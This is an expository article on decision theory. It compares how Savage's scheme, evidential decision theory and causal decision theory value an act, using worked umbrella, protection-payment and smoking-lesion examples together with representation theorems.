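# How decision theories value an act: act-indexed payoffs, conditioning and intervention

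## Three ways to value an act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when it is unsure what each would lead to. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. Most decision theorists accept the rule in this loose form but disagree about which probabilities to use.

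An act can be evidence as well as a cause. Someone who notices himself reaching for an umbrella may infer that the sky he glanced at a minute ago looked like rain. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts such evidence, so it values an act as highly as the news that one is going to do it. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. An older scheme, which the American statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, assigns no probability to the agent's own act, so the question of whether to count the act as evidence doesn't arise. In the formulas, Savage's scheme marks the act with a subscript on the payoff, EDT conditions on it with a vertical bar, and CDT marks it as an intervention with the word "do". All three lead to the same option in most everyday choices.

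### The rows of a table

An agent going out can take an umbrella or leave it at home. It gives rain a probability of 0.4. The number in each cell measures how much the agent values that outcome.

| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

The two options are the acts. The weather is the state, a full description of everything that matters to the outcome and is not up to the agent. An act and a state together determine a consequence, such as getting soaked or carrying an umbrella for nothing. The number attached to a consequence is its utility, or payoff. The probabilities and utilities are the agent's own, and one defence of using them comes from representation theorems, which derive both from the agent's preferences.

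In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage wanted a state to be a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". "Rain" leaves out details such as the wind and the length of the walk, but such omissions can be harmless. Savage illustrates this with a person who worries about the one brown egg in a dozen. "The brown egg is rotten" describes that small world completely, although the other eleven eggs can be good or bad in 2^11, or 2,048, ways. A coarse state is a set of finer ones, and using it is harmless as long as the missing detail doesn't affect the payoffs.

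The top row of the table assigns 6 to rain and 8 to dry weather. Probability theorists call such a function from states to numbers a random variable. We can call the top row X_take and the bottom row X_leave. The expected value of X_take is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and that of X_leave is 6, so the agent should take the umbrella. Bradley's chapter *Decision Problems* presents the whole theory this way, with options as random variables and the rational choice as the one with the highest expected value.

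Choosing an act a then means choosing one random variable X_a from a family that has one for each act. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, build the same structure from a set of actions, a set of states, and a function that gives a consequence for every pair of action and state. With the action fixed, this function becomes a map from states to consequences, which is how Savage defined an act.

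In Savage's form, the family of act-indexed payoffs is given as part of the problem. The problem includes no explanation of why the second entry of X_take is 8, and no probability that the agent takes the umbrella. The table assigns probabilities only to the states, which are its columns.

### When the act has a probability too

Suppose the agent has kept a record of whether it took the umbrella each morning and whether it rained. It takes the umbrella on half of the mornings, and more often when rain is coming, presumably because it responds to some change in the light or the air that it cannot name. Suppose also that introspection cannot improve on the record, so the agent uses the recorded frequencies as its probabilities for today.

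| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the umbrella | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It leaves the umbrella | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent's actual act is now a random variable, A, and so is its actual payoff, X. Each point of the probability space specifies both the weather and the act, so there are four points. X_take is still a random variable on this larger space, and it equals 6 whenever it rains, even when the agent leaves the umbrella at home and gets nothing.

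There are now three quantities that might serve as the value of an act. Savage's is the one already in use, the expected value of a row:

E[X_a] = Σ_s P(s) · X_a(s)

Here the sum runs over the states s. The evidential value is the payoff that the agent expects on learning that it does a:

E[X | A = a] = Σ_s P(s | A = a) · X_a(s)

The probability of rain is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 on mornings when the agent takes the umbrella and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 on mornings when it doesn't. So taking the umbrella has an evidential value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8, and leaving it has a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. An agent that follows EDT therefore leaves it. The formula works only for acts to which the agent gives a positive probability, which causes trouble for an agent that can foresee its own choice.

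The causal value is E[X | do(a)], the expected payoff when something sets the act to a and cuts its dependence on its own causes. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it presupposes a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the construction for a single decision. The graph has arrows from the state to the act, and from both of these to the outcome, so the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable given its causes:

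P(s) · P(a | s) · P(outcome | s, a)

Intervening on the act deletes the middle factor and sets the act to a in the last one. This leaves P(s) · P(outcome | s, a), so the state keeps its prior probability. Conditioning keeps the middle factor and uses it to revise the probability of the state by Bayes's rule. In the umbrella case, the middle factor for taking the umbrella is 0.75 given rain and 1/3 given dry weather. When evaluating that act, an evidential agent uses these numbers to raise its probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, while a causal agent does not use them and stays at 0.4. Hence E[X | do(take)] = 7.2 and E[X | do(leave)] = 6, and an agent that follows CDT takes the umbrella.

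Calculating the effect of an intervention therefore requires causal information that the table of joint probabilities does not contain. The same four numbers would fit a world in which carrying an umbrella caused rain. The arrow would then run from act to weather, do(take) would make the probability of rain 0.6, and the causal value of taking would be 6.8, the same as the evidential one. (Weather would also no longer be a state in Savage's sense, since it would be partly up to the agent.) Two agents with identical statistics but opposite views about what causes what can reach opposite decisions under CDT, but not under EDT.

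In the umbrella problem, the causal values equal Savage's because each cell of the first table held the payoff that the act would cause in that weather. Savage's formula applies to any family of random variables X_a, and it gives the causal answer when the X_a are the payoffs the acts would cause.

### The selection term

The relation between the conditional expectation and the expected value of the row is simple and rests on one assumption, called consistency. Under consistency, an agent who does a gets what a would have yielded, so X = X_a whenever A = a. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the assumption for any pair of variables: if the first variable takes a certain value by itself, forcing it to that value does not change the second.

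This requirement can fail. If the agent is annoyed when a spouse presses an umbrella into its hand, but not when it picks one up freely, then "the payoff of taking the umbrella" is ambiguous and no single X_take can represent it. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, express the requirement as a condition on interventions: setting a variable to the value it would have taken anyway must not change the distribution of the other variables.

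Given consistency, E[X | A = a] equals E[X_a | A = a], because on the event A = a the two variables are the same. Adding and subtracting E[X_a] gives

E[X | A = a] = E[X_a] + (E[X_a | A = a] − E[X_a])

The difference in round brackets is the selection term, which measures how much evidence doing a provides about what a would yield. Here are the numbers for the umbrella example.

| Act | Expected value of the row | Conditional expectation | Selection term |
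|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| Leave the umbrella | 6.0 | 8.0 | +2.0 |

The agent leaves its umbrella mostly on mornings that turn out dry, when leaving it has the highest payoff, and this adds 2 to the evidential value of leaving it. The agent takes the umbrella mostly on wet mornings, when taking it yields 6 rather than 8, and this lowers the evidential value of taking it by 0.4. The name fits how statisticians use the same quantity. If the patients who choose a drug are sicker than those who do not, their average recovery understates what the drug would do for patients in general, and the shortfall comes from who selected the drug.

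With causal payoffs X_a, the selection term also equals the difference between the evidential and causal values of an act. Both camps can accept this identity, but they disagree over whether the selection term belongs in the value of an act. The causal argument, as Everitt and colleagues report it, is that an act under my direct control should not alter my beliefs about things it does not causally affect. Evidential decision theorists reply that if the act is likelier in some states than in others, it carries information about the state, whatever the causal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacious acts with auspicious ones. Leaving the umbrella at home is auspicious, since it goes with dry weather, but it is not efficacious, since it does not prevent rain.

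A second way of writing the term makes it easier to see when it vanishes:

(1 − P(A = a)) × (E[X_a | A = a] − E[X_a | A ≠ a])

The right-hand factor is the difference between what a would yield on occasions when the agent does it and what it would yield on occasions when the agent does not. For leaving the umbrella, these values are 8 and 4, and half of the difference is 2. The factor is zero if the act is independent of the state, as it would be if the agent decided by tossing a coin each morning. It is also zero if a pays the same in every state, because then doing a is not evidence about what a would yield. The left-hand factor is zero when the agent is certain that it will do a. Conditioning on something already certain changes no probabilities, so the act's selection term is then zero for a reason unrelated to the weather.

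In statistics, where the aim is often to learn E[X_a] from records of people who chose for themselves, a zero selection term is a substantial assumption. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describes a treatment under three regimes: one that imposes it, one that withholds it, and one in which an observer records what people do. The simplest way to connect them is to assume that imposing the treatment would produce the same distribution of responses as the observer finds among people who chose it. Dawid adds that this assumption will often be hard to justify. Allocating the treatment at random justifies it, because random allocation makes the act independent of the state.

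The two theories can agree even when the selection terms are not zero. A choice between a and b depends on the difference in their values, and the evidential difference equals the causal difference plus the difference between the selection terms. Taking the umbrella has a causal value 1.2 higher than leaving it, but the selection terms differ by 2.4 in the other direction, so EDT ranks leaving it higher. If the agent's habits had followed the weather only half as closely, with a 0.5 probability of rain given taking and 0.3 given leaving, both evidential values would have been exactly 7 and EDT would have been indifferent. If the habits had followed the weather any less closely than that, EDT would also have favored taking the umbrella.

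### How the causal reading came about

Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from conditions on preference, and counted any function from states to consequences as an act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1965 that many of these functions describe nothing an agent could believe itself able to do, such as arriving late if the traffic is light and on time if it is heavy. He treated acts, states and consequences as propositions under one probability distribution and valued an act by the probabilities conditional on performing it, which is EDT. David Lewis observed at the start of *Causal decision theory* (1981) that causal relations "go unmentioned" in that theory. By then several people had proposed theories that included them. Robert Nozick had published Newcomb's problem in 1969, a case where conditional probabilities favour an act that does worse in every state.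 Robert Stalnaker had suggested in a letter to Lewis in 1972 that one should use the probabilities of counterfactual conditionals instead. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this suggestion in a discussion paper of January 1976 and published it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Armendt counts four early versions of the causal theory: theirs, Jordan Howard Sobel's, Brian Skyrms's and Lewis's. Statisticians call the X_a potential outcomes, meaning the results that an individual would have under each treatment, whether or not he receives it. The two traditions also share their main assumption, consistency. Sjölander finds it in Gibbard and Harper's remark that if I actually do a, then the nearest world in which I do a is the actual one.

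Gibbard and Harper value an act a by weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, this would follow". In the notation used here, their formula is a sum over payoffs, Σ_x x · P(X_a = x). Lewis's formula is a sum over what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a maximally specific account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it now does. In the simplest case, K lists the outcome each act would have, so it is a single column of a decision table. His formula is then Σ_K P(K) · X_a(K).

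Gallow proves in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two formulas agree under a few assumptions. The most important is that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have. The formulas agree because both compute the expected value of X_a, one by grouping the cases by payoff and the other by going through them state by state.

The first formula fails when there is no such fact. Gallow's example is a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is false that the coin would land heads if I bet, and also false that it would land tails. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the sum is zero and the bet looks no worse than declining, even though it is certain to lose at least $99. Lewis avoided this by letting the entries in a dependency hypothesis be chances. The cell for the bet then holds the average payoff weighted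 by those chances, which is −$99.50 for a fair coin, and X_a is again an ordinary random variable.

Philosophers dispute how much these differences matter. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation"; Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding that too ecumenical. Brian Hedden (2023) has argued that a decision theory built on counterfactuals is different from a causal one, and better. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT all held counterfactual theories, and that even Skyrms, who distrusted unanalysed counterfactuals, accepted a counterfactual version of his own theory. Gallow's textual case seems strong. Here, a causal reading takes X_a to be the payoff that would result if the agent did a, with everything the act does not influence held fixed.

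### Distributions without variables

Of the two formulas in the last comparison, the sum over payoffs requires only P_a, the distribution of the payoff under each act a, while the sum over states requires the variable X_a itself. Every X_a determines a P_a, but the reverse does not hold, and writers on decision theory switch between X_a and P_a with little comment.

The distributions P_a are enough to calculate expected utility. In Everitt and colleagues' statement of Savage's rule, each act has a probability distribution over what the agent will receive, and the agent picks the act whose distribution has the highest expected utility. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) makes the same point for statistics, where someone choosing among possible interventions needs to compare the distributions of the response under each one.

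Dominance and regret depend on which payoffs two acts give in the same state, which can't be determined from each act's payoff distribution alone. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. The regret of an act in a state is its shortfall from the best payoff available there. Suppose one act pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the only alternative pays 11 on heads and 1 on tails. The second act dominates the first and has no regret in either state. If its payoffs are switched, to 1 on heads and 11 on tails, its distribution is unchanged and its expected payoff is still 6, against 5 for the first act. But it no longer dominates, and its regret is 9 if the coin lands heads.

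The same information determines how much self-knowledge is worth. Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory" on which each agent maximises its own counterfactual utility rather than the population average. Suppose utility is either 0 or 1, and two populations both average 0.6 when everyone does an act and 0.4 when nobody does. In the first, exactly one of the two options suits each person, so people who know which one suits them will average 1. In the second, everyone who does well without the act would do equally well with it, so the knowledge is worth nothing and the best possible average is 0.6.

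Statisticians disagree about whether to assume potential outcomes at all. As Richardson and Robins explain, the usual approach puts the outcomes under all possible interventions on one probability space and uses consistency to construct the observed outcome, while Dawid's approach has only a collection of distributions, one for each regime, which need not share a space. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Dawid's earlier overview, *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), defends his approach as philosophically and mathematically more straightforward because it needs no new ingredients such as potential responses.

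Richardson and Robins take a position in between. They formulate consistency as an equation between distributions. The probability that a patient would have chosen the treatment on his own, and then has a given response, is the same whether or not someone imposes that treatment on him. This equation is enough to split E[X | A = a] into E[X_a] and the selection term. The selection term requires, for each act separately, a joint distribution of that act's payoff and the act the agent would choose if left alone. It does not require a joint distribution of X_take and X_leave, which dominance and regret need because they compare two acts in the same state.

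The distinction explains a remark by Everitt and colleagues that Savage's formula needs the P_a as an input, and that it is unclear what the input should be when the state is not independent of the act. Conditioning to obtain P_a turns the formula into EDT, and intervening turns it into CDT. In the umbrella problem, P_take gives the payoff 6 a probability of 0.6 under conditioning and 0.4 under intervention. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion by considering the states. Both theories can use Savage's formula with unconditional probabilities for the states, provided that the states are independent of the acts, but evidential theorists mean probabilistic independence and causal theorists mean causal independence. Rain is causally but not probabilistically independent of the umbrella, so an evidential theorist who wants to use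 the formula must define the states differently.

This can be done, though with a drawback, by having each column specify both the weather that goes with taking the umbrella and the weather that goes with leaving it, and by stipulating that the act is independent of the columns.

| | Rain whatever it does (0.12) | Rain with umbrella, dry without (0.48) | Dry with umbrella, rain without (0.08) | Dry whatever it does (0.32) |
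|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rows have expected values of 6.8 and 8, the same as the evidential figures. With each act at probability 0.5, the table also reproduces all four joint probabilities in the agent's record of its mornings, and the selection terms are zero. So the record alone does not determine how much of a conditional expectation comes from selection. That depends on which family of variables we use to describe the acts.

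The pairing of the weathers was also arbitrary. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.4 would give the same P_a and the same expected values, but would lower the largest possible regret from leaving the umbrella from 8 to 6. The middle columns are also implausible, because they require the umbrella to influence the weather. An agent that thinks umbrellas have no such influence gives those columns probability zero and is left with the causal family in the first table.

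## When the act changes the state: paying for protection

Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so "rain" and "dry" can safely head the columns of a decision table. Many other acts do affect what an agent would naturally write there. A standard example comes from Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. A driver parks in a rough neighbourhood, and a man offers to "protect" her car for $10, which she understands as a threat. A new windscreen costs $400, and she thinks the probability that hers will be smashed is 0.95 if she refuses and 0.05 if she pays.

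| | Smashed | Intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

Refusing is better by 10 in both columns, so it dominates paying. But her expected loss is 0.95 × 400 = 380 if she refuses and 10 + 0.05 × 400 = 30 if she pays. Savage's formula still favors refusing by 10, whatever the probability p of "smashed", because it gives −10 − 400p for paying and −400p for refusing.

The table breaks the rule that a state must not be up to the agent. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* counts a problem as well formed only if the agent does not believe that she can causally influence which state obtains. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three kinds of independence: logical, probabilistic and causal. The driver's states are logically independent of her acts, since all four combinations are possible, so logical independence alone is too weak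 a requirement to rule out the table. The states are not probabilistically independent of her acts, because paying changes the probability of a smashed windscreen, and they are not causally independent, because paying helps to keep the windscreen whole.

People can agree on every payoff in a table and still disagree about whether it has this defect. A textbook chapter also called *Decision Theory* retells Jeffrey's example of a nation deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons. War is worth −100 with the weapons and −50 without them, and peace is worth 0 with them and 50 without, so disarming is better by 50 whether or not there is war. A believer in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, which gives arming an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. Someone who thinks the weapons don't affect the probability of war can accept the dominance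 argument for disarming.

### Columns that list responses

We can keep Savage's formula if we choose better states for the columns. Each new state specifies what would happen to the windscreen under each of the two acts, much as the states in the last umbrella table did for the weather.

| | Smashed either way (0.05) | Smashed only if she refuses (0.90) | Smashed only if she pays (0) | Intact either way (0.05) |
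|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | −400 | 0 | 0 |

Paying now has an expected value of −30, and refusing has an expected value of −380. Refusing no longer dominates, because paying is better by 390 in the second column, where the threat is real. Refusing is still better by 10 in the two outer columns, where the payment changes nothing. The expected advantage of paying is 0.9 × 390 − 0.1 × 10 = 350.

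As in the umbrella table, the original probabilities don't quite determine the new ones. The zero in the third column rules out a man who attacks only the cars of people who pay him.

The new columns also pass a test for causal independence that Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, takes from Gibbard and Harper. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold under one exactly when it would hold under the other. "The windscreen is smashed" passes only in the outer columns, which have a total probability of 0.1. A whole response list passes in every case, provided paying the man wouldn't change how he is disposed to respond to payment.

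The difficulty with this repair is the number of acts that Savage's theory then has to rank, since it ranks every function from states to consequences. Even if we count only what happens to the windscreen, two acts with two possible outcomes each make 2² = 4 response lists, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign an outcome to every list. In the order of the table, paying is the function that gives smashed, intact, smashed, intact, and refusing is the one that gives smashed, smashed, intact, intact. The driver is not offered the other fourteen, and some of them are hard even to understand. For example, one leaves the windscreen intact in every state, including the state in which it gets smashed whether she pays or refuses.

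This may not be a contradiction, since the list covers only paying and refusing, and some third act might save the windscreen. But a complete state would also have to specify the result of that third act. If the lists covered all sixteen acts, there would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536, states, and vastly more functions defined on them. Enlarging the states to cover the extra acts therefore creates more acts that nobody can perform.

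### Probabilities that vary with the act

Jeffrey's repair keeps the columns "smashed" and "intact" and weights each cell by the probability of its column given its row. Paying is then worth 0.05 × (−410) + 0.95 × (−10) = −30, and refusing is worth 0.95 × (−400) = −380. According to the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey worried that agents may sometimes be unable to find any states that are independent of their acts. Such states are at least hard to find in an example from Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. You choose between £10 for sure and a coin toss for £20 or nothing, and nobody will toss the coin if you take the £10. This makes "the coin lands heads" a poor state. With Jeffrey's formula, the outcomes themselves can serve as the columns, and both options are worth £10.

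His formula, unlike Savage's, also gives the same answer however we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we replace "smashed" and "intact" with "the man keeps his word" and "the man breaks it". He keeps his word if he spares the car of an owner who has paid, or smashes the car of an owner who has refused.

| | Keeps his word | Breaks his word |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −10 | −410 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

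The probability that he keeps his word is 0.95 whether she pays or refuses, so unconditional weights give −30 for paying and −380 for refusing. Paying now scores 350 higher, whereas refusing scored 10 higher with the earlier pair of columns, even though both pairs divide up the same four possibilities. Jeffrey's conditional weights give −30 for paying and −380 for refusing in both tables.

The proof is short. Write V(B) for the payoff that the agent expects on learning that B is true. For any division of the possibilities into cells S₁, S₂ and so on, Jeffrey's rule says

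V(a) = Σ_i P(S_i | a) · V(a and S_i)

We can divide each S_i further into smaller cells T_ij. By the same rule, V(a and S_i) is the sum over j of P(T_ij | a and S_i) · V(a and T_ij). Substituting this into the first formula gives each term the weight P(S_i | a) · P(T_ij | a and S_i), which equals P(T_ij | a). So the finer division gives the same V(a) as the coarser one. Any two divisions have a common refinement, formed by intersecting their cells. Each gives the same V(a) as that refinement, so they give the same V(a) as each other.

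Schwarz counts this convenience in favour of EDT, along with two other points. Probabilistic independence is easier to define than causal independence. Also, V measures how desirable the agent finds a proposition, so under EDT she should choose the most desirable act, while a defender of CDT has to say that it is sometimes rational to choose a less desirable one.

The last point is weaker than it sounds, because "desirable" here means desirable as news. If paying did nothing to protect the car and was only correlated with parking on safer streets, it would be equally good news, provided the conditional probabilities were the same.

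### Hypotheses about what depends on what

Lewis's repair puts the causal information into the columns. Each column is a dependency hypothesis, a description of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. If the man's behaviour is fully determined, these hypotheses are the four response lists. If it is partly a matter of chance, a single hypothesis can give a smashed windscreen a chance of 0.05 if the driver pays and 0.95 if she refuses. A driver who is certain of that hypothesis needs a table with only one column, with entries −30 and −380. She doesn't need a view about whether a car that the man spared would have been smashed if its owner had refused.

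The method is more useful when she is unsure which hypothesis is true. For example, the man may be bluffing. If he is, the chance of a smashed windscreen is 0.05 whether or not she pays.

| | Real threat (q) | Bluff (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −30 | −30 |
| Refuse | −380 | −20 |

Refusing has an expected loss of 380q + 20(1 − q), which exceeds 30 when q is greater than 1/36, so she should pay even if she is 95 percent sure he is bluffing.

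Lewis's approach can also use the original columns, given suitable weights. As Gallow reports, Lewis called a set of states rich if, once we know the act and the state, learning the dependency hypothesis makes no difference to the value. "Smashed" and "intact" are rich in this sense, since paying and then finding the windscreen smashed costs 410 whether or not the threat was real. The weight of state s under act a is then

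Σ_K P(K) · P(s | a and K)

Jeffrey's weight, P(s | a), is the same sum with P(K | a) in place of P(K). The two weights differ only if the act is evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true.

Suppose the driver gives the real threat a probability of 0.1, but she tends to refuse when something she cannot name in the man's manner suggests a bluff. Given that she refuses, the probability of a real threat is only 0.02. Lewis's formula uses 0.1, which makes the expected loss from refusing 38 + 18 = 56, so she should pay. Jeffrey's uses 0.02, which makes it 7.6 + 19.6 = 27.2, so she should refuse. Both formulas correct the dominance argument by including the effect of paying on the windscreen, but only Jeffrey's also treats her refusal as evidence that the man is bluffing.

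### What the representation theorems prove

All these formulas assume that the agent has probabilities and utilities. A representation theorem starts instead from her preferences and shows that if they satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, she ranks options as if by expected utility.

Savage obtained probabilities from bets. If an agent would rather receive the better of two prizes in the event of E than in the event of F, she counts E as more likely than F. His axioms ensure that these comparisons fit exactly one probability function, and they determine her utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, the proof needs constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state, and mixed acts, which match one act if an event occurs and another if it does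 not.

Constant acts are needed because a bet reveals beliefs only if its prizes are worth the same in every state. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* gives the example of a choice between fortunes of $500,000 and $400,000 in ten years. Someone may think 60 percent inflation more probable than 10 percent and still prefer to bet on 10 percent, because the money would buy more. Savage answered by describing the prize in more detail, as "$500,000 after 60 percent inflation". But the corresponding constant act must then deliver $500,000 after 60 percent inflation even in states where inflation was 10 percent. Adding detail to keep a consequence's value stable makes it harder to imagine an act that produces that consequence in every state.

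R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that constant acts are implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with an act that brings total bliss for everyone, even in states where a meteor wipes out the human race. Luce and David Krantz later weakened the assumptions, but Joyce argued that the theory still required too many acts. *Decision Theory* defends these acts as an idealisation and argues that thinking about our attitudes to them can help us choose among realistic ones. That seems reasonable for ordinary bets but less convincing for the driver, who would need a preference about an intact windscreen in a state where both of her options leave it smashed.

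Savage's theorem also provides no way to detect that the driver's table has the wrong columns. If the columns are "smashed" and "intact", a driver who prefers to pay violates the axioms, even though the mistake is in the table.

Ethan Bolker's 1966 theorem, which Jeffrey adopted, doesn't require preferences over impossible acts. The agent instead has preferences among propositions, including propositions about what the agent does, so acts have probabilities as well as utilities. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such probabilities. The driver compares "I pay" with "I refuse" as pieces of news and needs no opinion about combinations that cannot occur.

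The drawback is that her preferences no longer determine her probabilities. If we set the value of a proposition that is certain to be true at zero, the same preferences fit a whole family of alternatives:

P_λ(x) = P(x) · (1 + λV(x))

V_λ(x) = V(x) · (1 + λ) / (1 + λV(x))

Suppose the driver assigns a probability of 0.5 to paying. Her expected payoff before choosing is then −205, so we add 205 to every payoff to bring the average to zero. Taking λ = 0.002 gives the second column below.

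| | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she pays | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Probability of "smashed" if she pays | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| Probability of "smashed" if she refuses | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Value of paying | 175 | 130 |
| Value of refusing | −175 | −270 |

Both columns rank every proposition about her act and the windscreen in the same order. V_λ rises whenever V does, and the product of P_λ and V_λ is a constant multiple of the product of P and V, so the values still average correctly. She pays on either description. But we cannot tell from her preferences how effective she thinks the payment is, or even whether she thinks a smashed windscreen is as likely as an intact one. A smashed windscreen has a probability of 0.5 in the original and about 0.30 in the alternative. The ambiguity disappears only if her values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because λ must then be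 zero.

Joyce removed it in another way, by starting from two relations instead of one. The agent has preferences and also a basic judgement of which propositions are more likely than others, which has its own axioms. Together the two relations determine a unique probability function, and utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. This approach gives up Savage's ambition to derive belief from preference alone.

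Joyce then proved a more general theorem about conditional preference, which compares prospects under suppositions. The driver can suppose that she pays in two ways. She can add "I pay" to her beliefs and revise the rest accordingly, which leads to EDT, or she can ask what would happen if she were to pay, which leads to CDT. The theorem covers both, so it favors neither theory, but it gives CDT a foundation as secure as EDT's. Armendt (1986) had pursued the same goal in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) builds on the theorems of Bolker and Joyce, adds conditional propositions, and sets out to recover Savage's theory as a special case under particular assumptions about the objects of choice.

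None of these theorems shows that an agent really has those probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility can also be represented as having beliefs that violate the probability axioms and following a rule other than expected utility maximization.

### Adding interventions to Savage's theory

Savage's axioms don't mention causes. Two more recent proposals add them explicitly.

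Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, describes the world by a set of variables and splits the decision into two steps. The agent first chooses a policy, which fixes some variables and leaves the others to nature. She then chooses a Savage act, which is a monetary bet on the variables left free. In the driver's case, paying would be a policy, and a bet on the state of the windscreen would be a Savage act. This makes constant acts much less strange, since a constant act is now a sum of money that she gets whatever happens to the windscreen.

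Schenone uses the bets to define causation. The agent treats payment as a cause of the windscreen's condition if her beliefs about the windscreen differ between two policies that fix every variable except the windscreen and differ only in the value they set for payment. To separate such beliefs from ordinary conditional ones, Schenone considers a bet that a man earns more than $100,000 a year, made either after learning that he chose to go to college or after forcing him to go. Learning that he chose to go tells us something about his ability, but forcing him to go does not.

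Three axioms then guarantee a unique causal graph whose arrows match the agent's causal judgements. She needs a fourth to calculate the effects of interventions from correlations, as Pearl's method does. Schenone thus derives Pearl's assumption that a graph can represent causation. The derivation requires preferences about some remote possibilities, such as a policy that sets a person's intellectual ability. Schenone accepts this because his decision maker is a researcher's statistical model, and he offers the axioms as standards for such models without claiming that people satisfy them. Because the axioms apply to bets made under a given policy, they are more useful for working out what the driver should believe would follow from paying than for deciding whether she should pay.

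Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, address the choice itself. Their agent does not know which causal graph is correct and has a probability for each candidate g. She values an act by

Σ_c u(c) · Σ_g P(g) · P_g(c | do(a))

where c ranges over consequences. This has the same structure as Lewis's formula, with graphs in the role of dependency hypotheses. For the driver, one graph has an arrow from payment to windscreen and another lacks it. If the graphs carry the chances used earlier for the real threat and the bluff, she should again pay when the first has a probability above 1/36.

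Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues give their theorem its causal content by adding to Savage's axioms the assumption that choosing an act amounts to intervening on a variable in the true causal model. Their proof follows a standard proof of Savage's theorem and divides each event according to the graph that holds. Schenone recovers a graph from preferences, while they assume that a graph governs the problem and that choice is an intervention on it. They say they want to avoid the debate between causal and evidential decision theory, but the added axiom commits them to the causal side. An evidential decision theorist could accept all of Savage's axioms and reject this one, because it requires the driver to ignore any evidence about the man that her own choice provides.

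## When act and outcome share a cause: the smoking lesion

Paying the man was evidence about him and also protected the windscreen, whereas in the smoking lesion problem the act has no effect on the outcome the agent fears. The problem supposes, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless. Some people have a genetic lesion that gives them an urge to smoke and also tends to cause cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. An agent who would enjoy smoking, and who doesn't know whether she has the lesion, must decide whether to smoke.

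Statisticians call the lesion a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlated even though neither affects the other. Other versions of the problem keep this structure but change the story, for example by replacing the lesion with a parasite. CDT recommends smoking, while EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Lewis accused EDT of an "irrational policy of managing the news", and the researcher Benya Fallenstein calls the smoking lesion the canonical example. Sjölander chose it as a running example because it seems less controversial than Newcomb's problem.

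### Working through the numbers

Suppose half the population has the lesion. 80 percent of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20 percent of people without it. The risk of cancer is 0.5 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, whether or not the person smokes. Smoking adds 10 to the payoff and cancer subtracts 100. Each entry below is the payoff averaged over getting cancer and not getting it.

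| | Lesion (0.5) | No lesion (0.5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −40 | 0 | −20 |
| Abstain | −50 | −10 | −30 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both columns. The dominance argument is sound here by causal standards because the agent's choice cannot affect whether she has the lesion. Intervening on the act leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.5 and the risk of cancer at 0.3, so the causal value is −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining.

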